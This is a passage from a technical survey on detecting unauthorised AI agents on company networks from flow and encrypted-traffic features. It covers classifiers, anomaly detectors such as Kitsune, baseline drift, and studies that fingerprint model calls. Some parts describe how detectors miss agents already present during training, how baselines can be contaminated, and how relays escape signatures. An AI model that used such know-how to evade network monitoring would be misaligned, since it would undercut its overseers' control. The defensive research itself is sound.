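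Addresses are the most obvious source of label leakage. The labels in CIC-IDS2017 are based on addresses and times, so a model given those fields can reconstruct the labelling rule and score almost perfectly without learning anything about attacks. Engelen and colleagues advise removing both addresses, the source port, the flow identifier and the timestamp, but leave the destination port open to debate. Pekar and Jozsa remove it because a model could otherwise learn that port 22 means password guessing. A simple test is to train a model on the suspect field alone. If the model does well, the field probably reveals the label.

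Deleting the addresses may not be enough. Engelen and colleagues found that their forest distinguished the leftover fragments of different attacks by features such as header length and the initial window size, which depends on the software at each end. If a team runs all its agents on one virtual machine and records ordinary work on employees' laptops, the detector may learn to recognise the virtual machine. The remedy is to run agents and ordinary programs, including behavioural twins, on the same machines.

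### How a decision-tree ensemble classifies a flow

A decision tree puts a flow through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. Here is a small invented one:

```
Longest gap between packets over 0.5 s?
├─ no:  other
└─ yes: median gap under 0.1 s?
        ├─ no:  other
        └─ yes: mean incoming packet under 600 bytes?
                ├─ no:  other
                └─ yes: AI program (36 of 40 training flows)
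```

The model call in the previous section had a longest gap of 1.18 seconds, a median gap of 0.05 seconds and a mean incoming packet of 405 bytes. The call reaches the last line, where 36 of the 40 training flows came from AI programs, so the tree gives it a score of 0.9. A file download from a slow server would leave this path at the third question because its packets are large. A live sports ticker that waits a second and then sends a burst of short updates would get the same score as the model call.

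The training procedure chooses the questions automatically, often by measuring how mixed each resulting group of flows is. A common measure is *Gini impurity*, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of flows that come from AI programs. An even mix has an impurity of 0.5 and a pure group has 0. Suppose 50 of 100 training flows come from AI programs. A question about the longest gap splits them into one group of 40 AI flows and 10 others, and a second group of 10 AI flows and 40 others. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. A question about whether the port is 443 puts 48 AI flows and 42 others in one group, and 2 AI flows and 8 others in the second. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.48. The question about the gap gives the lower impurity, so the procedure uses it first, then repeats the search within each group.

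A single tree tends to pick up quirks of its training data. A *random forest* combines perhaps 100 trees, each trained on a different random sample of the flows, and scores a flow by the share of trees that classify it as an AI program. If 83 of 100 trees do, the score is 0.83. *Boosted trees* are trained one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a widely used version.

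### Deep networks, pre-trained models and language models

On single flow records, neural networks have little advantage over trees. Silva and colleagues compared three tree ensembles with two neural networks on GeNIS. All five scored highly, but the trees generalised slightly better and ran more efficiently. One of the networks was an LSTM, which is designed for sequences, but it received one flow at a time, so the comparison did not test how well it learns from sequences of flows.

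Parkar and colleagues' network takes a sequence of 20 flows as input. It reached an average F1 of 96.65%, against 82.34% for a random forest that classified each flow separately. Some of that gap must come from having data on 20 flows instead of one, so a forest given totals over the same 20 flows would have been a fairer comparison. El Mahdaouy and colleagues conclude from their survey that context helps when an attack leaves a pattern over time or across machines, and that the size of the gain depends heavily on how strictly researchers test. An agent episode leaves such a pattern, so a sequence model is a reasonable choice for session records. However, doubling the number of flows takes about four times the computation in a standard transformer, and a network that reads a sequence in both directions can't classify it until it ends.

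*Pre-training* is useful when labels are scarce. The model first learns from unlabelled traffic, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a sequence, and then needs fewer labelled examples to learn the detection task. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which pre-training improved a standard measure of ranking quality by more than 9% on some datasets. The method suits the detection of AI programs because any company has plenty of unlabelled traffic, but few have labelled agent episodes. However, it requires a large amount of unlabelled traffic, and the results are sensitive to details of the training task.

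A language model can also classify traffic without being trained on it. *From Flows to Words* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) turned each flow from a public dataset into a short text, added warnings such as "sends far more than it receives", and asked several small open models whether the flow was an attack. With bare instructions, the models often gave the same answer for every flow. With the warnings, a model of seven billion parameters reached 79% accuracy on 200 flows, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on 2,000. With an adjusted threshold, a model caught all 849 attacks in a test of 1,700 flows, but it also flagged 750 of the 851 harmless flows. XGBoost had 95% accuracy on the dataset's full test set.

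These were small models even for 2025, and a current one might do much better, but speed would still be an obstacle. Rehman and colleagues processed between a few hundred and a few thousand flows an hour on one graphics card. At 3,000 an hour, a million flows would take two weeks. They suggest screening all traffic with a fast tree model and passing only doubtful flows to the language model, which seems a much better use for it.

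### Attacks and networks that the detector has never met

All the scores so far are for attack types that were in the training data. To find out how detectors handle a new type, Zaro removed one type at a time, retrained on the rest and tested on the missing one. He kept the false positive rate at 1% and repeated the experiment with five random samples. The figures below are the average shares of flows caught.

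| Type left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoS | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Port scan | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Average of all six types | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |

The same four models had caught at least 99.9% of the types of attack they were trained on. All four caught the unseen DDoS attacks, probably because the training data still included ordinary DoS attacks, which look similar. The results also varied between random samples. The forest caught over 80% of unseen port scans with two of the samples and about 25% with the other three. Zaro trained new models in the same way on the corrected 2018 dataset, where the forest averaged 83%, XGBoost 71% and the convolutional network 29%.

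Anomaly detectors don't need examples of attacks, but the two that Zaro trained on harmless traffic alone missed most attacks. At the same 1% false positive rate, an autoencoder caught 4.6% of attack flows on average and an isolation forest, which scores a flow by how easily random cuts separate it from the others, caught 10.5%. Harmless traffic contains many odd flows, and an attack sets off an alarm only if it looks stranger than nearly all of them. Both detectors ranked most attacks above most harmless flows, so they would have scored well on a summary measure that ignores the threshold.

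A detector trained on one network may also perform worse on another. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that the same attack with the same settings can produce different traffic on two networks, because users, layout and internet provider differ. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that performance drops substantially when researchers train on one dataset and test on another. A company that buys a trained detector should therefore test it on its own traffic before relying on its published scores.

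Both problems apply to AI programs. CIC-IDS2017 predates coding agents by years, so every agent is an unseen type for a detector trained on it. Agents are probably a harder case than Zaro's, because most of what they do resembles harmless work more than it resembles any attack in the dataset. For a detector trained on agent traffic, the equivalent of Zaro's test is to leave a whole harness out of the training data, for example by training on Claude Code and Codex and testing on OpenClaw. Leaving out a model provider or an office would show whether the detector has learned how agents behave or only where a few products connect.

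### Where examples of AI traffic can come from

The most dependable way to get labelled traffic is for researchers to run the agents themselves, as Li and colleagues did for their ANT dataset. They can then label the traffic from the agents' logs with near certainty. However, traffic recorded this way may be unrealistic. Goldschmidt and Chudá, who surveyed 89 public datasets, say that most contain lab traffic and that it tends to be simpler than a real network's. A detector trained on one configuration of an attack tool may also fail on another, according to Engelen and colleagues. Researchers should therefore vary the harness, model, task, machine and network when they record agents.

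A company can also label its own traffic by using endpoint records, like those in Anderson and McGrew's system at Cisco, to match network flows to program names. This provides real examples amid real background traffic. It only works for agents that someone can recognise by name on the endpoint, so home-made ones would mostly be labelled "Python" or "other". Decoy servers can record traffic from real attackers' agents, but not the agents' calls to their models, and the labels are less certain.

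Synthetic records are the cheapest source of training data. In *Knowledge-to-Data*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) had four commercial language models each write a million records of Wi-Fi traffic, containing normal use and two kinds of attack. Classifiers trained only on these records were tested on real ones from a public dataset, and the best F1 score, averaged across classes, was 0.956. However, 97% of the traffic was normal in both the synthetic and the real data, so a classifier that labelled everything normal would score about 0.955 if the average weighted each class by its size. The scores for the two attacks are therefore more informative than the average.

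The models also had a lot of help from Kampourakis and colleagues, who gave them the Wi-Fi standard, papers on the attacks, and rules for each feature's values that came from 100,000 records of the real dataset. The researchers print a statement by ChatGPT as evidence that it had not been trained on the dataset, but this is weak evidence because a language model can't look up what it was trained on.

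Someone would have to record real episodes of agent traffic before writing comparable rules for it. Synthetic records could then add variety, such as slower connections or longer replies, with little effort. They can't show how an unrecorded harness behaves, and the final test should use real traffic in any case.

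## Training a detector on live traffic

Labelled recordings of agent traffic are scarce, and a detector trained on one network may do badly on another. Training the detector on the network it will monitor avoids both problems in principle, because it needs no labels and its baseline reflects that network's normal traffic. If an office runs a backup at two every morning, a detector trained there learns to treat it as normal, while one trained elsewhere might raise an alarm every night.

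Such a detector can detect an agent only if the agent's traffic differs from what was on the network before. Whether it does depends heavily on when the detector was trained and how it has updated its baseline since.

Detectors for live traffic use the same models that researchers train on stored captures. The usual choices are isolation forests and autoencoders, the two anomaly detectors that Zaro trained on harmless recorded traffic.

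### Scoring by isolation

*RIFT* (2026) describes how to build an isolation forest. The program draws a small random sample of flows, then picks a random feature, such as bytes sent, and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. It splits the flows into those below that value and the rest. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every flow is alone or the tree of splits reaches a maximum depth. It then builds more trees from other samples. *IsolationForest* in Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, builds 100 trees by default, each from 256 records.

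Suppose that 255 flows in a sample each sent less than 1 megabyte and one sent 40 megabytes. If the first cut is on bytes sent, it falls at random between about 0 and 40 megabytes, so it has a 97.5% chance of separating the big upload from all the other flows. An ordinary flow has many close neighbours, so it takes far more cuts to isolate.

The score of a flow is

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n))

where E[h] is the number of cuts needed to isolate the flow, averaged over all the trees, and n is the sample size. The term c(n) is the average number of cuts to expect in a tree of that size. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), which applies the method to a particle accelerator, gives it as

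c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, with H(m) ≈ ln m + 0.577

For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c is 12.24 − 1.99, or about 10.2. A flow that takes 5 cuts on average scores 2^(−5/10.2), or about 0.71, while one that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5 and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

The method is fast because each tree needs few flows. But each cut uses a single feature chosen at random. If an agent's flows stand out in only one of 80 features, nearly all the cuts fall on the other 79, and the agent may score barely higher than other traffic.

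A standard isolation forest needs stored training data. Other versions update the trees as new data arrive, such as the one in *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020).

### Scoring by reconstruction

An autoencoder takes in the features of a flow, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1, and passes them through a middle layer with fewer neurons than there are features. A final layer then estimates the original values. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the output match the input as closely as possible. The middle layer is too narrow to copy everything, so the network has to rely on regularities in the data, for instance that flows with many packets usually have many bytes.

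The anomaly score is the root mean squared error between the input x and the reconstruction y,

RMSE = √( Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

where n is the number of features. Here is an invented example with three features:

| | Bytes sent | Packets sent | Duration | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar flow | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Its reconstruction | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar flow | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
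| Its reconstruction | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The second flow gets a high score, even though none of its values is extreme, because it combines many bytes with few packets. The neural network has learned that byte and packet counts rise together.

This also means an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct a flow from a program that is new to the network. If a new coding agent downloads packages from the same servers as `npm install`, and in much the same way, those flows will probably get low scores. Its model calls are more likely to get high scores, as long as nothing else on the network sends a large request, waits, and then receives a long series of small packets.

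### Kitsune

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) presented an early detector that trains autoencoders directly on passing traffic. The detector is designed for cheap routers, which have too little memory to store an hour of packets and too little processing power to train a large neural network, so it learns from each packet once and then discards it.

A single packet reveals very little, so Kitsune describes it with statistics about the recent traffic around it. It doesn't need to store old packets to compute these. For packet sizes, it keeps only a weight w (roughly, a count), a sum and a sum of squares. The mean is the sum divided by w, and the standard deviation is the square root of (sum of squares / w − mean²). Before adding a new packet, Kitsune multiplies all three stored numbers by

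2^(−λt)

where t is the time in seconds since the last packet and λ sets how fast old traffic loses its influence. With λ = 1, one second without a packet halves everything.

Suppose the packets from a laptop to a certain server have a weight of 4, a mean size of 1,000 bytes and a standard deviation of 100. After one second, a packet of 1,400 bytes arrives:

| | Weight | Sum | Sum of squares | Mean | Standard deviation |
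|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4,000 | 4,040,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| After the decay | 2 | 2,000 | 2,020,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| After the new packet | 3 | 3,400 | 3,980,000 | 1,133 | 205 |

The decay doesn't change the mean or the deviation, but it gives the new packet more influence. Without the decay, the mean would have risen only to 1,080.

Kitsune computes 23 such statistics for each packet, covering the size, number and spacing of packets, grouped by sender, by pair of machines and by individual connection. It computes each one with five values of λ, from 5 down to 0.01, which makes 115 features. With the slowest decay, old traffic loses half its weight every 100 seconds. That is long enough to cover a model call, but an agent may then wait ten minutes for tests to finish, by which time the call's weight has fallen to 2^(−6), or 1.6%. Kitsune's features therefore describe individual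 moments in an episode much better than the episode as a whole.

Kitsune works out which of the 115 features tend to rise and fall together, and gives each group its own small autoencoder. Another autoencoder takes the errors of the small ones as its input, and its own error is the final score. If two of the small autoencoders usually have high errors at the same time, a high error in just one of them can raise the final score. Dividing the features also reduces computation. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, using 35 small autoencoders instead of a single one raised the speed from about 1,000 to 5,400 packets a second.

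Kitsune is an online learner only in the sense that it trains on packets as they arrive. During training, it updates its networks with every packet and raises no alarms. After a time that the user sets, it stops learning, which fixes its baseline, and starts scoring.

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune mainly on a network of eight surveillance cameras, which they attacked in eight ways, and also on a small Wi-Fi network where they infected a camera with the Mirai botnet malware. Each time, Kitsune trained on the first million packets, which covered between 8 and 52 minutes of traffic. It did nearly as well overall as two methods that could go through the stored data repeatedly, one of them an isolation forest. But a developer's laptop has more varied traffic than a security camera, which sends much the same traffic all day, and half an hour of a developer's morning may not include a single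 software update.

Parts of Kitsune remain in use. *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features* (2025) keeps the decaying statistics and drops the autoencoders. Kitsune's attack recordings have become a public test set, but their timestamps leak which recording session each flow came from. In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classifier's F1 score on the recordings fell from 0.984 to 0.662 once it no longer had the timestamps.

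### Later test results

*Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (2025) says that detectors trained only on harmless traffic produce too many false positives for practical use. Other studies report more mixed results.

Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026), in *NetVAD*, tested an isolation forest and a larger model related to the autoencoder, built on a network pre-trained on a large amount of traffic. They used ToN-IoT and IoT-23, two public recordings of attacks on internet-connected devices, and withheld addresses, ports and timestamps from both detectors. On ToN-IoT, the forest caught 90.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5.9%, and the larger model caught 96.2% with a false positive rate of 5.0%. These results are much better than Zaro's, partly because the false positive rates are higher. Fürst and colleagues also used 2,000 labelled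 attack flows to choose the alarm threshold, but a company that trains on its own traffic usually has no labelled attacks.

The same two methods did worse on IoT-23. Detectors can be compared without choosing a threshold by using the AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless flow. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The isolation forest's AUC was 0.953 on ToN-IoT but 0.692 on IoT-23. Another team's isolation forest had scored 0.567 and 0.492 on the same two datasets. The teams prepared the data differently, which apparently matters about as much as the choice of method.

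Kitsune's results are just as uneven. *Expectations Versus Reality* (2024) tested it and a similar detector, HELAD, on several public datasets and found that results differed greatly between datasets. On CIC-IDS2017, 97% of HELAD's alarms were correct, but it caught only 37% of attacks. The study suggests that datasets often lack a representative sample of harmless traffic. Kitsune's scores also vary widely between datasets in *Catching Every Ripple* (2026), which compares 18 older methods on data that changes over time, though much of that data isn't network traffic.

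*ZT-SDN* (2024) reports the most favourable result. It trained Kitsune's network separately for individual pairs of communicating machines, using four sets of real traffic, and got no false positives. An isolation forest and two other methods did worse. The test contained only harmless traffic, so it doesn't show how many attacks the detector would have caught. Still, the result makes sense, because traffic between two machines varies much less than the traffic of a whole office.

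These results suggest that anomaly detection works best where normal traffic is narrow and regular. An agent that starts calling a model from a payroll server or a door camera should be easy to detect. On a developer's laptop, the detector has to distinguish the agent's traffic from that of package downloads, test runs, video calls and perhaps an approved agent. None of the attacks in these datasets involved a coding agent, so the results are only a rough guide to what to expect.

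*Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (Malacarne, Hoel-Høiseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in live use that monitors part of a national mobile network for faults. It reconstructs recent measurements, as an autoencoder does, and forecasts the next ones. The operator's engineers accepted a precision of 60–70% if they could check the false alarms easily. They cared most about whether an alarm led to a useful decision. Unauthorised programs are a different target from faults in telephone equipment, but the engineers' attitude probably carries over. A detector that gives the destination and start time of the odd traffic will be much easier to work with than one that gives only a score.

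### How quickly a baseline goes out of date

The longest public measurements of drift come from CESNET3, the network that connects Czech universities and research institutes and serves about half a million people a day. Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026), in *CESNET-TimeSeries26*, recorded its traffic for 995 days. For each of 40 institutions and addresses, they trained a forecasting model on the first year of traffic, then left it unchanged for 20 months. A detector built on such a model raises an alarm when traffic differs too much from the forecast, so forecast error limits how well the detector can work.

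The unchanged model's median error rose from 25.5% at first to 123.9% by the end, on a measure that runs from 0 to 200%. A model of the same kind, retrained every 30 days on the most recent year, stayed near 29.5%. After about 2.3 months, the unchanged model's error was 1.5 times the retrained model's, and Koumar and colleagues recommend retraining every two to three months.

The distribution of daily flow counts also changed from one year to the next, and the change was statistically significant for 82.6% of the network's members. The median Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.25. For example, a typical member might have stayed below a certain number of flows on 40% of days in one year and 65% in the other.

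Traffic on company networks also drifts. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) sorted traffic to a large corporation's public services into clusters of similar records. In the cluster that changed most, 39 of 4,265 older records (0.9%) were outliers, compared with 1,926 of 10,326 newer ones (18.7%). A detector with a fixed baseline would have flagged newer records in that cluster at about twenty times the rate of older ones, whether or not anything was wrong.

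Traffic at a university falls sharply every Christmas and summer, and a detector with less than a year of data will raise an alarm unless someone excludes those dates. When Koumar and colleagues calculated the expected level for each year from the other years, Christmas and the summer break deviated from it by only roughly 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. A partial sensor failure in 2024 still stood out at 3.0, and a change to the Wi-Fi service in November 2023 at 5.6.

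Training on more history didn't help by itself. For one institution resembling a university, a model trained on 40 weeks had a relative error of 1.37, and one trained on two years had 1.39. Only a model that also included a yearly cycle did better, with an error of 0.87. Businesses without terms and long holidays would have a weaker yearly pattern, but most still have quarter-ends and a quiet August or December.

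### Frozen, retrained or continuously updated

There are three basic ways to maintain a baseline. The first is to freeze it after training, as Kitsune does. The second is to retrain on a schedule, and the third is to update with every new flow or packet. They differ mostly in how long a change continues to set off alarms:

| | An unauthorised agent arrives | An approved agent arrives | Gradual drift |
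|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Alarms continue | Alarms continue | False alarms increase month by month |
| Scheduled retraining | Alarms until the next retraining | Alarms until the next retraining | Small effect if retraining is frequent enough |
| Continuous updating | Alarms for a short time, then none | Alarms for a short time, then none | Little effect |

The first two columns match in every row because the detector has no information about which agents are approved. Any setting that makes it accept an approved agent sooner also makes it accept an unauthorised one sooner. Someone has to distinguish between them by deciding which new traffic may enter the baseline.

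Continuous updating leaves the least time for that decision, and it can perform very badly without safeguards. *METANOIA* (2025) describes a detector that learns continuously from the activity logs of individual machines. With its safeguards removed, the detector raised 340 false alarms on average, and its precision was 0.018, so fewer than one alarm in fifty was correct. Logs aren't network traffic, but the example shows that updating alone doesn't prevent false alarms.

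Mirsky and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the detector score each record first and learn from it only if the score is low. It could then keep training indefinitely without learning from obvious attacks. El Mahdaouy and colleagues similarly recommend that running statistics lag behind the traffic, so that a flow can't influence the figures used to judge it. But a detector that learns only from low-scoring records never learns to accept a newly approved agent, because the agent's traffic scores high, and it immediately starts learning from any unauthorised program that resembles ordinary traffic.

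A company could also retrain only when it detects drift, but drift tests make errors too. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared several tests by counting false alarms over 30 days without drift and measuring how often they detected real drift. The KS test did best, with few false alarms and up to 90% of drift days detected. A more elaborate method, MMD, also raised very few false alarms but detected almost no drift at its default settings. A drift test also can't show whether the change came from a new version of Windows or from a hundred new unapproved agents.

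Retraining a detector can change which events it flags, even if its accuracy stays about the same. Malacarne and colleagues compared one model for thousands of radio sectors (the areas that single antennas cover) with separate models for six of them. Their errors were within a few percent of each other, but only about half of all the alarms raised by either came from both. This overlap varied from about 25% to 75% depending on the random numbers used to start the training. Before a retrained detector replaces the old one, it makes sense to run both on the same week of traffic and have someone look at the alarms that only the old one raises.

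For most companies, scheduled retraining with a review is probably the best choice. Koumar and colleagues' figures support retraining every two to three months on at least a year of traffic. The long window has a drawback here, since a year of traffic includes every unauthorised program that ran on the network in that time.

### Programs that were there during training

Mirsky and colleagues state that Kitsune has to train on traffic without attacks, and they warn that it may miss an intruder already on the network. They call the assumption of attack-free training traffic practical for networks such as camera systems. It is much less safe in an office where some developers have been running unapproved agents for months.

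A rough calculation shows how even a small share of an agent's flows in the training data lowers the isolation forest's score for that agent. Suppose the agent's flows are very similar to each other and unlike anything else, and five cuts separate them from the rest. If none of them were in the training data, a new flow from the agent scores 0.71, as before. If they made up 1% of the training data, a sample of 256 contains about three. Separating the new flow from those three takes another c(3) ≈ 1.7 cuts, which lowers the score to 0.64. At 10%, the sample contains about 26 of them, c(26) is about 5.7, and the score falls to 0.48, which makes the agent's flows look slightly more ordinary than average.

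The effect can be more abrupt with autoencoders. The simplest alarm threshold that Mirsky and colleagues describe is the largest error during training, so one very strange packet during that period can raise the threshold for all later traffic. An attacker can also deliberately contaminate a baseline by sending misleading traffic while the detector trains.

This failure produces no alarms, so people find it only if they look for it. One sign is an alarm when a program changes, for example when an agent that has run unnoticed for a year switches to another model provider. A more direct check is to list the outside servers that the baseline treats as normal and ask who approved each one.

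The most obvious remedy is to give people fresh laptops with only approved software, record their traffic for two weeks and train the detector on it. This recording contains no unapproved agents, but it also lacks quarter-end and holiday traffic, and it goes out of date. The recording is probably more useful as a check. If a type of traffic is common on the ordinary laptops but absent from the clean ones, someone should find out which program produces it.

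Another option is to filter the training data with signatures. Mirsky and colleagues advise users to run a signature system such as Snort alongside Kitsune, especially if the network may already be compromised. To help detect unauthorised AI programs, the filter could remove every connection to a known model service that can't be attributed to an approved program. The detector then wouldn't learn to treat those connections as normal, however many employees make them. But traffic from an agent that calls its model through a relay the signatures don't cover would stay in the data.

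Comparing a machine with similar ones helps when few of them run the program. If one accountant's laptop uploads large amounts of data to an unfamiliar server all day and forty other accountants' laptops don't, it stands out even if it was doing so before training began. A separate baseline for each machine can't reveal this, because the laptop's behaviour hasn't changed. The comparison fails in a team where half the members run the same agent.

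Separate records for each machine are still worth keeping, because totals can hide the source of a change. In one part of the Czech network, the number of flows rose about tenfold between April and July 2023 and then fell back. A single address accounted for 99.5% of the excess and existed only during those months. Koumar and colleagues don't say what it was. A baseline trained on the whole group that spring would have set normal traffic at about ten times its usual level.

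### Waves of false alarms after approved changes

The opposite failure is a burst of false alarms, which is easy to notice. If a company installs an approved coding agent on 200 laptops on a Monday, the detector could flag most of them by noon. An update to an existing program can also cause false alarms if it changes how or how often the program connects.

The alarms in such a wave start within hours of each other, involve the same few servers and match an entry in the company's list of planned changes. Malacarne and colleagues' system makes a wave easier to spot by showing how many measurements across the network are abnormal at the same time. In one case, the number of rejected messages of a certain type had jumped. The engineers traced the jump to a planned change meant to reduce signalling traffic and accepted the new level as the baseline.

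A wave of alarms with a known cause can still include unauthorised installations, so dismissing all of it would be a mistake. If an organisation installs an approved agent on 200 laptops and alarms come from 212, twelve people may have installed it without permission. Immediately retraining the detector on all the new traffic would stop the alarms, but it would also make those twelve installations part of the baseline.

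A delay between recording and retraining prevents this. The company might hold new traffic out of the baseline for two weeks while someone checks the alarms against the list of approved installations. It then adds traffic from the 200 approved laptops to the training data and leaves out traffic from the other twelve. The alarms continue during the review, but the monitoring software can group them under one heading so that analysts don't have to open each one. The delay needs to be longer than the review usually takes, or unreviewed traffic will enter the training data automatically.

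A company can also prepare the detector in advance by running the new agent on a few test machines and adding the recorded traffic to the training data before the wider release. This should prevent most of the wave, but if the whole company shares one baseline, the detector will then accept the agent on any laptop, including those of the twelve people without permission. Separate baselines for groups of machines reduce this problem, as long as the groups match the approvals. If only some members of a team may use the agent, the detector also needs a record of who they are.

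## Recognising an AI program from encrypted traffic

A detector that learns a baseline of traffic flags changes from it, so it can miss an agent that was already running when training began. A classifier that recognises the form of AI traffic could flag the agent however long it had been running, as long as AI traffic differs from other traffic in some way that is still visible after encryption.

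A company often doesn't need a classifier based on packet patterns, because a signature is enough when a laptop connects to a server whose name or address belongs to a known model provider. Packet patterns become useful when a relay, a content-delivery network or an encrypted ClientHello hides the provider, or when the model runs on another machine inside the company.

Researchers have tried to recognise AI programs from two positions. A monitor on the user's side, such as the company's gateway, records the encrypted model calls. A website that an agent visits can decrypt the agent's requests and run scripts in its browser, but it receives none of the model calls. Most of the features available at one position are missing at the other, so a high score for a website's detector is not evidence that a gateway could recognise agents equally well.

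### Model calls on the user's side

Most of the work on recognising AI programs from encrypted traffic comes from privacy research, which studies what an eavesdropper could learn about someone who uses a language model. A company's network monitor is in the same position as the eavesdropper.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the packets of a streamed reply reveal the topic of the question. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from a public collection. They then trained boosted trees, an LSTM and a small transformer only on the sizes of the encrypted records and the time between them.

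These classifiers scored above 98% on the area under the precision–recall curve for 17 of the 28 models. A score of 100% would mean that a classifier ranked every question about money laundering above every other question. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82–84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71–78%). Packet sizes alone were enough in most cases.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the classifiers would perform if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching 5–20% of the target conversations. The sample is too small to support that precision figure. Suppose a classifier raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions. By a common rule of thumb, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/11,716, or about 1 in 3,900. That would mean 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated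 conversations, against 0.05 to 0.2 correct alarms, so the precision could be as low as 2–7%.

All the traffic in this experiment came from language models, and the classifiers only had to distinguish one topic from others. McDonald and Bar Or didn't test whether they could distinguish a model's reply from other traffic, such as a video call or a software update. Streamed replies clearly have a lot of structure, though, so a classifier that can separate two topics on the same model can probably also distinguish a model's reply from a file download.

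### Which model, and what task

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, from September 2026, tested whether traffic reveals which model produced a reply. The researchers sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, for a total of 60,000 interactions. They ran open models on their own server, although the title refers to cloud services.

The paper's abstract gives a balanced accuracy of 97.7% for identifying the model. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across classes, so random guessing among ten models would give 10%. In a more detailed experiment, a random forest tested only on prompts absent from its training data reached 95.7%.

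The most informative features described *bursts*, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. The forest reached 94.2% with burst features alone, 87.8% with packet sizes, 66.5% with timing, and 30.2% with total volume and direction. The server sent each piece of text as a separate message, so the bursts depended on how each model divides text into tokens and how fast it produces them.

One of the burst features, the size of the smallest burst in a reply, may be a shortcut. This size hardly varied within a model, but it took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers suggest that it may reflect data that the server adds to the reply. For example, if the server included the model's name in every message, the length of the name would help to identify the model, but another company's server might not include the name.

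The forest was fairly robust to a larger set of models, with 92.2% accuracy for twenty, but less robust to changes in how the models were used. When the researchers trained it on one set of prompts and then added instructions before and after each prompt, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are, reduced accuracy to between 75.0% and 88.8%. An agent's harness adds its own instructions to nearly every call, so a monitor should be trained on traffic from real harnesses rather than from plain questions.

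The same paper tested whether traffic reveals which of ten types of task, including coding, contract analysis and medical questions, a team of agents is working on. When every agent contacted every other, a forest classifier identified the type with a balanced accuracy of 85.3% from all the team's model calls and 66.5% from only one agent's calls. When a central planner passed on the messages, the figures were 86.0% and 78.0%. The abstract gives a best result of 90.7%.

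This partial visibility matters to a company whose sensors cover only some of the machines that a team of agents runs on. However, a forest trained on one way of organising the team and tested on the other reached only 52.0%, down from 83.0%. Its predictions therefore depended partly on how the team communicates, not only on the task. The traffic was also unusually clean because the researchers recorded the agents' calls on a loopback interface, which a machine uses to send data to itself, so the packets never crossed a network.

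None of these tests included a label for ordinary software. The forest could only label traffic as one of ten models or one of ten tasks, so it would have given one of those labels to traffic from a nightly backup too.

### AgentPrint

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* comes closer to recognising agents. It presents AgentPrint, a classifier for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, files and tools. The researchers chose 50 of the most popular custom GPTs that use tools, wrote 150 prompts for each, and recorded the traffic of an automated browser as it held the conversations. After removing poor recordings, they had 7,311 conversations.

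AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. This turns a conversation of any length into a table of fixed size and keeps the order of events, which an ordinary flow record loses. A convolutional network, a type often used for images, then searches the table for patterns. For example, when ChatGPT creates a picture, the traffic starts with some text, followed by a wait and then a large burst.

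AgentPrint's average F1 over the 50 GPTs was 0.824 with only the ChatGPT traffic, and 0.866 when it also used the browser's other connections, such as those to sites that a GPT linked to. GPTs with unusual tools were the easiest to identify, and AgentPrint often confused those that mostly write text. Another test measured how well it recognised what a GPT was doing, such as creating an image, calling an outside service or only writing text. The paper's main text gives an F1 of 0.924 for this test, but the appendix gives 0.889.

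These are good results for 50 candidates, but several choices made the task easier. The researchers left out GPTs without tools and discarded text-only replies of fewer than 500 characters. They also assumed that the user talks to one GPT at a time and does nothing else on the web. A gateway has to separate the conversation from the browser's other traffic.

Custom GPTs also differ from the coding agents that a company may want to find. A custom GPT's tools run on OpenAI's servers, so the laptop's traffic contains no package downloads or website visits by the agent. AgentPrint identifies one GPT among others at the same provider, and assumes that the monitor already knows from addresses or a jump in traffic that the user has contacted ChatGPT. The test didn't include ordinary software either.

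### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments tested whether a connection came from an AI program. Such a test would have to include programs whose traffic resembles model calls, such as live captions, sports tickers and translation scripts, and above all behavioural twins.

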